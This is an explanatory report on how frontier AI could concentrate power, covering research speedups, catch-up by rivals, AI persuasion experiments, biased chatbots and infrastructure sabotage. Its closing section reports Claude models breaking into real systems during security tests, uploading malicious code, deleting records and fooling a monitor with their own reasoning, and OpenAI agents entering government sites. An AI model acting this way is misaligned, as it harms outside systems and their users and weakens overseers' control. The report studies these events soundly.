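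Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains in informal polls, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company would speed up by much less, because its projects still have to wait for experiments and decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were adding eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in their productivity.

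A single year of faster progress is also weak evidence that e is positive. The rate of progress could have risen once and then stayed constant, which would make k larger and leave e at zero. Something like this has happened before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but it was caused by the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

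OpenAI's data on pretraining also point to faster progress. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that loss on the company's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The decline became much steeper in 2026.

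But OpenAI attributes most of that acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation. The acceleration also followed a very slow period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because OpenAI was improving its models mainly at later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Zvi cites, suspects the shape of the curve may partly reflect how OpenAI measured it. AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's newest models, which is stronger evidence for feedback. The company thinks AI could conceivably produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

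Faster research helps less without good ideas to test. According to The Decoder, the volunteer who maintains the model-training contest estimated that about 70% of the AI models' ideas could in principle be adopted, but many were not very original. He praised one optimisation from GPT-5.5 as clever.

According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic survey in which only 4 of 18 respondents thought Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic's acceleration has so far come mostly from AI helping human researchers, and that acceleration could fade if the researchers run short of ideas that AI cannot supply.

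### How followers catch up

A follower doesn't have to repeat all the leader's work. It can read published research, train on the leader's outputs, hire the leader's staff or steal from it. Suppose a follower is six months behind, and the leader's discoveries let it cover each month of the leader's progress in 0.8 months. In a year, it covers 15 months of that progress, and its lag falls to three months. Copying alone cannot put the follower ahead, because once it catches up there is nothing left to copy.

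Sometimes just knowing that a method works is enough to help rivals catch up. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Davidson, gives the example of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. OpenAI announced o1 with a graph showing that the model's results improved as it used more compute on each answer, and this made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training techniques to make its own reasoning model, R1.

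Training a model on a rival's outputs is called distillation. The follower sends many questions to the leader's model and trains its own model to give similar answers, which can transfer skills without revealing how the leader's model works. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A leader can make distillation harder by watching for unusual accounts, but can prevent it completely only by not selling access at all.

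Employees also take knowledge with them when they move. Anthropic's founders, for example, had worked at OpenAI. Some also steal files, and in January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Stealing a finished model would save a rival far more work, because its trained parameters are a large file that the rival could run on its own chips.

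The follower can also narrow the gap if the leader slows down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. If the leader alone did so, a rival could catch up by as much as a month for each month of delay.

The gap between the best closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a good measure of how quickly capability spreads. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that this gap averaged about three months, and the best open-weight models are still some months behind.

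A lag of this length limits how long a developer can keep a given capability to itself. But if the leaders are now improving twice as fast as in 2025, a three-month lag is as large a gap in capability as a six-month lag was then. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models, so the real gap is larger. A follower with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many AI workers.

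These ways of catching up might also stop working as AI takes over research. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would decline sharply once no human employee knew the important secrets. There would be nobody to hire away or bribe, and the leader's AI would also be better at blocking cyberattacks. That seems right for trade secrets, but a company that sold access to its best model would still show rivals what the model could do.

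### Could one country outgrow the world?

Davidson applies the e = 1 case to whole economies. Today the US economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and if both grow at the same percentage rate, that ratio will stay the same. After AGI, a country could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output and so more workers and robots. If this made larger economies grow faster, the largest could end up producing more than 99% of the world's output without attacking any other country. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth that much.

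Trade is a problem for this argument. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output first. Davidson thinks an AI lead could achieve this, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If the US economy became eight times as large relative to everyone else's, its share would be

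(8 × 25) ÷ (8 × 25 + 75) ≈ 73%

The United States and its allies already have more than half. But no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Cutting off trade suddenly might reduce everyone's output to a third. Davidson thinks a leader could accept that loss if its economy were doubling every year or faster, or could avoid most of it by ending trade gradually.

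Davidson is most convinced by the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign factories make robots and other new products. Those factories could then build the next generation themselves. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer, and rivals could still take apart and copy any robot or phone they managed to buy. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would be difficult for a democracy and might be easier for a small group that had seized power.

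Members of a winning bloc would also have to worry that some of them would later outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 equal partners could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. This risk might deter some countries from joining, though a single government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

Even a temporary lead could have permanent effects if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would stay ahead even after others copied its technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of the world's output could claim much more than 60% of the resources in space.

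Davidson considers it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the world. In his example, a company with a monopoly on frontier AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots and has nine months before rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. The company would succeed if its capital doubled every month:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

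The company would have only about $1.7 trillion at the one-year doubling time he expected soon after AGI. He later decided that a software intelligence explosion could make faster doubling more likely. The company would still need governments to leave it alone while it built more industry than all of them had.

Sytsma's model, published by the research organisation RAND, includes both copying and growth. It tracks the gap between two economies in AI quality, AI use and hardware. In about a fifth of the simulations, the follower was on course to catch up. Depending on the assumptions, between 39% and 62% of simulations ended with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's after 20 years. A longer head start widened the gap but hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

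These percentages depend on Sytsma's assumptions and are not forecasts. Sytsma drew the strength of AI's self-improvement evenly from a range between −0.3 and 0.5, so a lead in AI quality was self-reinforcing by assumption in more than 60% of the simulations. Those simulations produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. In nearly all the other cases with a hundredfold gap, the leader spent its extra income on hardware, used more AI, and improved its AI through experience. This slower route gave the follower more time to respond. Strong restrictions on the leader's hardware and expansion, imposed once it was five times as rich as the follower, prevented 93% of the hundredfold gaps that did not involve self-improving AI, but only 12% of those that did.

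### Models that outsiders cannot use

A lead gives its owner access to capabilities that others do not yet have. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Every new model goes through a period of internal deployment, because its developer can use it before customers do. The developer can use it for the most valuable work, such as AI research, and may give its own staff a version with fewer safeguards.

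If internal models speed up research, the leading company has a reason to keep them to itself. Selling access would let rivals train on the outputs and use the model to improve their own, and serving customers would take chips away from research. Stix and colleagues expect developers to hold back more models for these reasons, possibly for as long as the models remain in use. But customers pay for the chips, and a company that stopped selling its best models could lose those customers to a rival. A secret lead would be easiest to maintain if it lasted only a few months or if a government funded the company.

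Anyone who judged Anthropic only by its public models would have underestimated how much the company had sped up. METR's investigation found three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026. Including them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case of a company openly restricting a model. Anthropic introduced it in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Anthropic's staff had access before the announcement. A small number of outside customers also received it, as did organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, which were supposed to use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Project Glasswing's members included Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google and JPMorgan Chase. Google, a direct rival of Anthropic, therefore had access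 to a model that most governments and companies did not.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute showed that Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself, turn them into working attacks and carry out multi-stage attacks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster's analysis of the jump in overall capability, suggests that the model may have been ahead of trend because it was unusually large. In that case, the jump would be temporary, and later models would improve more slowly.

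The exclusive access lasted about two months, until Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on June 9. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so the public did not get everything that the selected organisations had. The two months gave the Glasswing partners time to start repairing their software before others had a similar tool. A controller with hostile aims could have used the same period to attack unrepaired software, and would have had no reason to announce the model first.

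## Manipulating voters, officials and public information

A controller with a better model than anyone else's could also use it to influence people. Someone who does not yet govern may need votes, and even a government with obedient officials and soldiers governs more easily with public approval. A controller could talk to voters one at a time, run crowds of fake accounts, bias the AI systems that people ask for advice, or pressure individual officials. Researchers have run large experiments on AI conversations with voters, but most of the evidence on the other three methods comes from cases that became public.

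### Conversations that change minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI political persuasion, which tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, the chats moved opinion by about 9 points in the average condition. The most persuasive combination of methods would move it by an estimated 16 points, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed.

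Models told to supply a lot of information were the most persuasive, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. This surprised many campaigners, since campaign emails and advertisements usually try to provoke fear, anger or hope, as AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* points out. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

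Ten times as much training compute added only about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Training a model specifically to persuade could add more. In one method, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would work best. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Both a controller and its opponents can therefore run persuasive conversations without a frontier model.

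The more persuasive models were often less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to invent facts made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

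Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues tested AI persuasion during real election campaigns in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). In the American experiment, 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, then chatted with a model that argued for one of them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). About 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles took part in similar experiments before their 2025 elections (Scientific American). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the American chats moved preferences by 2 or 3 points out of 100, and that political advertising usually shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to facts.

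Small average shifts can still change votes. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that about one in 25 participants in the United States, and about one in 10 in Canada and Poland, changed which candidate they intended to vote for. He warned that intentions are not the same as votes. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which makes the result more impressive, but they had also agreed to listen.

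### Newer models and expert opponents

Newer models have done at least as well. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, chatting with a model raised support for giving immigrants without legal status cheaper college tuition by about 20 percentage points, while a short video by a human advocate raised it by 13.5 points. An earlier study with an older model had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. No chatbot in the first experiment refused to argue for its assigned side.

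Instructing models to use facts made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-4.1's effect from about 17 points to 13. A campaign therefore could not assume that the best instructions from 2025 would work on the next model.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters and with professional canvassers. The debaters, four of them world champions, were paid to research issues they had helped choose. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than the canvassers. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a person.

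Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limits also cut the number of factual claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12. The advantage may be smaller in speech, because saying 294 words takes much longer than a second.

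The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with whether people thought their partner had lied. People's ability to notice errors would therefore provide little protection against a controller who did not care about accuracy.

AI can also get people to take political action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a chat with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to mobilise supporters than to convert opponents.

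### How long the effects last

In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. About a third remained in the American election study. The longest follow-up was in the contest with debaters and canvassers, where Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

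A single conversation therefore matters most in the last weeks of a campaign. Researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. This gap is important because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week.

### From conversations to votes

Suppose a campaign reaches 20% of voters and 3% of those switch to its candidate. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so it changes the margin by two votes:

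0.20 × 0.03 × 2 = 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points. That would have been enough to reverse the 2024 presidential result in Wisconsin, where the margin was less than one point, but not Poland's 2025 presidential election, where it was 1.8. An equal campaign for the other candidate would cancel the effect. The danger comes from one side having better AI or reaching more people.

| First campaign | Opposing campaign | Change in margin |
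|---|---|---|
| Reaches 20%, switches 3% | None | 1.2 points |
| Reaches 20%, switches 3% | Reaches 20%, switches 3% | 0 |
| Reaches 20%, switches 3% | Reaches 20%, switches 2% | 0.4 points |
| Reaches 20%, switches 3% | Reaches 5%, switches 3% | 0.9 points |

In the third row, the first campaign's model is 50% more persuasive, about the same gain that the best training methods achieved in the 2025 experiments. The fourth row shows that a large advantage in reach can matter more.

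A 3% switching rate is close to the 4% that Rand reported for the United States, but Rand's participants gave an AI their full attention and answered immediately afterwards. If vote switching faded as quickly as the change in preferences, about 1.3% would still have switched a month later, and the margin would change by roughly half a percentage point.

Reaching the voters would be harder than running the model. Talking to 20% of an electorate of 150 million would take 30 million conversations. At 14 minutes each, the median length in the contest with the debaters, that is seven million hours, or a year's work for about 3,900 full-time canvassers. AI could do this easily, but 30 million people would have to agree to spend 14 minutes discussing politics with it. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion. Most people have other things to do, and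 anyone who dislikes the conversation can end it.

The owner of a popular chatbot already has people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that suppliers of persuasive AI could gain power even if every campaign can buy the same service, because the suppliers decide which positions their models can be used to argue for. If a supplier's model produced better arguments for lower taxes than for higher ones, the two sides would pay the same price for unequal help. Cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a rich one, as long as the supplier treats both alike.

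### Choosing what the public will think

A ruling elite could try to shape public opinion beyond a single election. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) examines which opinions such an elite would choose to produce if opinions became easy to change. In the paper's model, a government needs majority support for its policies but does not know which policy it will want next year. The model also assumes that large shifts in opinion take disproportionately more resources than small ones.

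For example, suppose 70% of voters support a policy that the government also supports. There is a 50% chance that the government will want to reverse it next year, and reversing it would then be worth $500 million. Moving opinion by x points costs x² million dollars. If the government waits, it has a 50% chance of having to pay $400 million to bring support down to 50%, an expected cost of $200 million. It could instead spend $44 million now to reduce support to about 63%, which would leave a 50% chance of paying another $178 million:

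$44 million + 0.5 × $178 million = $133 million

The government therefore does better by weakening support for a policy it currently agrees with. A divided public is cheaper to turn around later.

If persuasion cost twice as much, the same plan would cost $267 million. Doing nothing would cost the government only $250 million on average, so it would leave public opinion alone. In the model, cheaper persuasion therefore makes manipulation worthwhile in cases where governments used to accept what people thought.

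Competition can change the result. If a rival will govern next year, an evenly divided public is dangerous for the current government, because the rival can sway it just as cheaply. The government may instead try to raise support so high that the rival will not pay to reverse it. In the example, if a reversal is worth $500 million to the rival, support must reach about 72%. But if persuasion became more than five times cheaper, even unanimous support would not deter the rival, and both sides would again prefer a divided public.

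Kunievsky assumes that opinion stays where the last government put it. But in the experiments, about 85% of the AI's effect had disappeared after several months, so a government might have to keep persuading people just to hold opinion in place. The model also assumes that only the party in power can change opinion, which fits a state with controlled media better than a democracy in which critics can answer. The model is more useful for understanding what those in power would want than for predicting what they could achieve.

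### Crowds of fake accounts

Fake accounts can make an opinion look more popular than it is. Someone running them needs accounts that platforms will accept, believable identities, and enough workers to keep the accounts active. AI mainly reduces the need for workers.

People faked public comments on a large scale before advanced AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal rules requiring equal treatment of internet traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. Investigators could identify many of the fakes because they repeated the same wording or came in bulk. A language model could word each comment differently, making it harder for officials to spot fakes and tell what the public thought.

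AI accounts can also take part in ordinary discussions without attracting suspicion. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich revealed that they had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. Some of the comments described invented experiences, such as working as a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them.

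People who run influence campaigns have more trouble attracting attention than avoiding detection. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. They also used AI to write social media comments, which appeared to draw little attention.

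The Russian campaign did better, but it relied on more than AI. Its operators set up a research centre in Latin America as a front, staffed by local people who apparently did not know who they were working for. They also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the claims spread far enough that officials denied them. A real office and a plausible leak seem to have been more useful than many comments.

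OpenAI can report only what it finds on its own service. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in such a report, so the known campaigns may be the less careful ones. Platforms can still limit both kinds of campaign by checking identities and removing accounts that act together. But a controller who owned the platform could choose not to, or could promote favourable posts without any fake accounts.

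A false impression of public opinion could also matter in a crisis. During a coup, for example, a few hours of apparently overwhelming support from fake accounts might sway officers who are waiting to see which side their colleagues will join, even if the accounts are exposed the next day.

### Advisers that favour their owner

People also ask chatbots for information about politics. A biased adviser could reach them without an advertisement or an invitation to debate, and its owner would need only a product that people already use. If 60% of voters consulted the same chatbot and it switched just 0.5% of them, the margin would change by

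0.60 × 0.005 × 2 = 0.006

or 0.6 points. Rival campaigns could not easily cancel this, because they would have no similar product and might not know about the bias.

A writing assistant can influence people even when they have not asked for its opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media was good for society. Those given an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side were more likely to take that side in their writing, and their answers to a later survey shifted the same way.

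In several documented cases, the answers of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, changed to suit Musk, or appeared to. In February 2025, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk had often raised, in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. In July, users noticed that a new version sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on disputed subjects.

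These cases show that very few people can alter what millions of users read. One employee with access to the instructions was apparently enough, though the cases do not show that Musk ordered each change. Crude changes like these are easy to notice, and even deliberate changes can have mixed results. When The New York Times tested successive versions of Grok in 2025, it found that the answers had moved to the right on more than half of its political questions but to the left on about a third.

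Governments can openly require chatbots to be biased. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot declines to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Users can easily notice a refusal, but they would have more trouble noticing that an AI adviser answered every question while leaving out the strongest argument for one side, especially if its developer had covertly trained the bias in instead of writing it into the instructions.

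Outsiders can test an AI adviser for political bias by asking it the same questions about different parties and comparing its answers with those of other chatbots. This works less well if the adviser treats testers differently from ordinary users, or if only a ministry can use it. A minister who receives a biased summary of a confidential file may have nothing to compare it with.

An honest AI adviser could leave people better informed than they are now. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* describes how AI can gather public information about candidates, adapt it to what a voter already knows, and answer follow-up questions in dozens of languages. It also warns that models invent facts and have political biases. These flaws should be compared with those of the sources people would otherwise use, including political advertising, much of which is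 also selective or misleading.

AI can also improve a discussion without changing anyone's position. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues gave one person in a heated online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, though neither changed their policy positions. The same company could offer this service or a biased adviser, so it matters a great deal who can inspect the system.

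### Pressure on individual officials

Someone who controls an AGI may need millions of conversations to change an election, but only a few to change a vote in a legislature. They could bribe or threaten the members whose votes matter, or send them false information. To do this, they would need to know the members' debts, ambitions, friends and secrets, which intelligence services used to need large staffs to gather.

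Peru in the 1990s is an unusually well-documented case from before modern AI. Vladimiro Montesinos, President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief, bribed judges, politicians and the owners of television channels, and kept detailed records. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido used those records to compare the bribes in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004). A typical payment to a channel owner was about 100 times as large as one to a politician, which suggests that Montesinos regarded the news media as the most important check on the government.

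AI could do much of the reading and listening that such an operation requires. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems used for policing, surveillance or military purposes in countries including the United States, China and Russia. It found that using centralised government data for political punishment was one of the features that enabled authoritarian practices, and that such features appeared in democracies as well as autocracies. A controller with access to tax, travel and medical records would know far more about an official than a campaign knows about a voter. The weak results for personalised arguments are therefore little guide to how well blackmail would work, since blackmail relies on fear of exposure rather than persuasion.

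AI can also help people deceive officials directly. In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style, and contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. A US official said the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated. Officials can protect themselves by confirming unusual messages through another channel, though this is harder when they have only minutes to decide.

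Officials who are pressured may also report the attempt. Suppose a controller needs three votes, and each official approached has a 20% chance of giving in and a 5% chance of reporting the attempt. If the controller approaches ten officials, the chance that at least three give in is 32%, and the chance that at least one reports it is 40%. With 20 officials, these rise to 79% and 64%. AI can replace the staff who collect the information, but an official could still report the attempt.

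Records are another risk, as Montesinos discovered. After the 2000 election left Fujimori's party without a majority in congress, Montesinos paid opposition members to switch sides and filmed at least one of the payments. That September, someone leaked the film to Canal N, a small cable channel Montesinos had not bribed. Within two days of the broadcast, Fujimori announced new elections, and by the end of November he was out of office.

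## Sabotaging state systems and hiding loyalties in AI

A controller who could not win over enough voters or officials might try to keep them from acting by disabling the computer systems they use. Coup plotters used to send soldiers to the telephone exchange and the radio station. Much of the work done there now depends on software, which an attacker can reach from another country, and many institutions run the same software.

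### Why one failure can stop many institutions

Banks, ministries and telecoms companies rent computing from the same few cloud providers, check passwords through the same login services and build their websites from the same free software components. In October 2025, a software bug at Amazon Web Services and the efforts to repair it knocked out services in Northern Virginia for 15 hours, according to CyberScoop's *With each cloud outage, calls for government action grow louder*. That outage and one at Microsoft the following week disrupted hundreds of organisations, including Starbucks and the messaging app Signal.

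Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of disabling any one system. If five ministries run five unrelated systems, the chance of disabling all of them is

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%. If all five rely on one provider, the chance is 20%. Sharing also helps the defence, because one repair protects every customer and a large provider can afford better security staff than a county government. A country that moves its offices to a single provider will probably have fewer small failures but a higher risk of a very large one.

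Vote counts are better protected than the systems around them. Thousands of local offices run American elections, and nearly all votes leave a paper record that officials can recount. Voter lists, electronic check-in at polling stations and websites that publish results are easier to disrupt. In May 2014, hackers got into the network of Ukraine's election commission days before a presidential election. They couldn't alter the paper ballots, but they planted a fake result to appear on the commission's website. Experts removed it shortly before it would have appeared, yet Russian state television broadcast it anyway.

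Armed forces keep their most sensitive systems on separate networks, but they depend on commercial companies for much of their transport, supplies and communications.

### Why timing matters more than damage

About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's army used. Western governments blamed Russia. Viasat could replace the modems, so the attack was useful mainly for its timing. Its effect is uncertain, because Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first called it a huge loss of communications and later said the army had other channels.

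A few hours can matter even more in a struggle over who governs, because officers and officials choose sides quickly and want to know what others are doing. During Turkey's attempted coup in July 2016, the plotters took over the state broadcaster but left mobile networks and private channels working. President Erdoğan used a presenter's phone to speak to the country and ask people to go into the streets. By morning the coup had failed. The plotters might have done better if the phones had been down that night.

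A would-be ruler also has reason to avoid lasting damage, since he would need the banks and power stations after taking power. A short failure that looked like an accident would suit him better. Elections have fixed dates, so even a brief failure can disrupt voting. If a county lost its voter list on election day, it would have to use provisional ballots, and some voters would give up and go home.

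Cutting communications can also backfire. Egypt's government shut down almost all internet access on January 28, 2011, and the protests grew. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour has argued that the shutdown helped spread the protests because people had to go outside to find out what was happening.

### Why hacking has often disappointed attackers

Hacking has achieved less in politics and war than many people expected. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) examines five major disruptive attacks in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine and finds that all had limited strategic value, which it attributes to a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Attackers who want a large effect usually need months of quiet preparation, and if they hurry, they achieve less or lose control of what they release. The NotPetya malware hit Ukrainian banks and ministries in June 2017,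 then spread around the world, damaged Russian companies too, and cost about $10 billion.

AI could weaken part of this trade-off. Preparing hundreds of intrusions at once used to take a large staff of specialists, any of whom might leak the plan. A controller with a large lead could give that work to AI agents, which might also find flaws nobody else knew about. But more agents would not necessarily give him more control. Several incidents in 2026 provide evidence on both points.

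### AI agents that entered real systems

In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target computer. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In each run, a single copy of a model worked for between 10 and 34 hours.

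In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the test.

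Anthropic initially described these incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that they were not in one and had acted recklessly. One of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide the evidence. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as severe.

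OpenAI confirmed on September 25 that its agents had accessed US government websites. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026), the agents collected public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and the Census Bureau, and OpenAI found no sign that they had compromised the commission's systems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that one agent used login details it had found online to get census data that was already public. OpenAI said none of the US incidents was a breach, but its review also identified a breach of an Australian government health website.

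In *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, Huamani and Burke (2026) describe a more aggressive attempt found by the research laboratory Transluce. Agents apparently from OpenAI tried a rudimentary hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office and failed. Transluce also found suspicious activity aimed at the Justice Department and several state governments, but could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI.

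The agents in these incidents were trying to finish tests or gather information, and nobody had told them to weaken a government. The incidents show that a model can carry out a multi-step break-in without human help, which would save an attacker a great deal of skilled labour, but they don't show that it could disable a national payment network. They also suggest that a plotter would have trouble controlling such agents, since one that attacked the wrong company could expose the whole plan.

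People have also deliberately used AI for attacks. Smith (2025) reported in November that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mainly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further cyber, surveillance and influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These attackers depended on a company that could monitor them and close their accounts, whereas someone who owned the model would not.

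### The outages of November 2026

KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* lists a series of accidental failures within one week. On November 11, a failure at Microsoft interrupted email and other office tools around the world. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network kept flights across the United States on the ground for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on November 16. The next day, Apple and Marriott had outages, and the National Security Agency lost an internal network used for classified messages. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) cites an analysis by the researcher Rohit Krishnan, who found no run of outages as bad since August 2013.

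The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft, for example, blamed a defect in a network fix, and Apple blamed an internal update. According to IBTimes UK's *CIA and US Spy Chiefs Hit by Data Breach*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee on November 18 that the outages were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack.

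Real intrusions came to light the same month. Hackers had entered an unclassified system that the CIA uses to analyse public information. According to WSOC-TV's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026), officials believe the hackers used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer originally designed to help defenders and released earlier in the year. The FBI was investigating an apparent hack of its national crime database, and another attack affected a system for paying farmers. No public evidence connects any of these intrusions to the outages.

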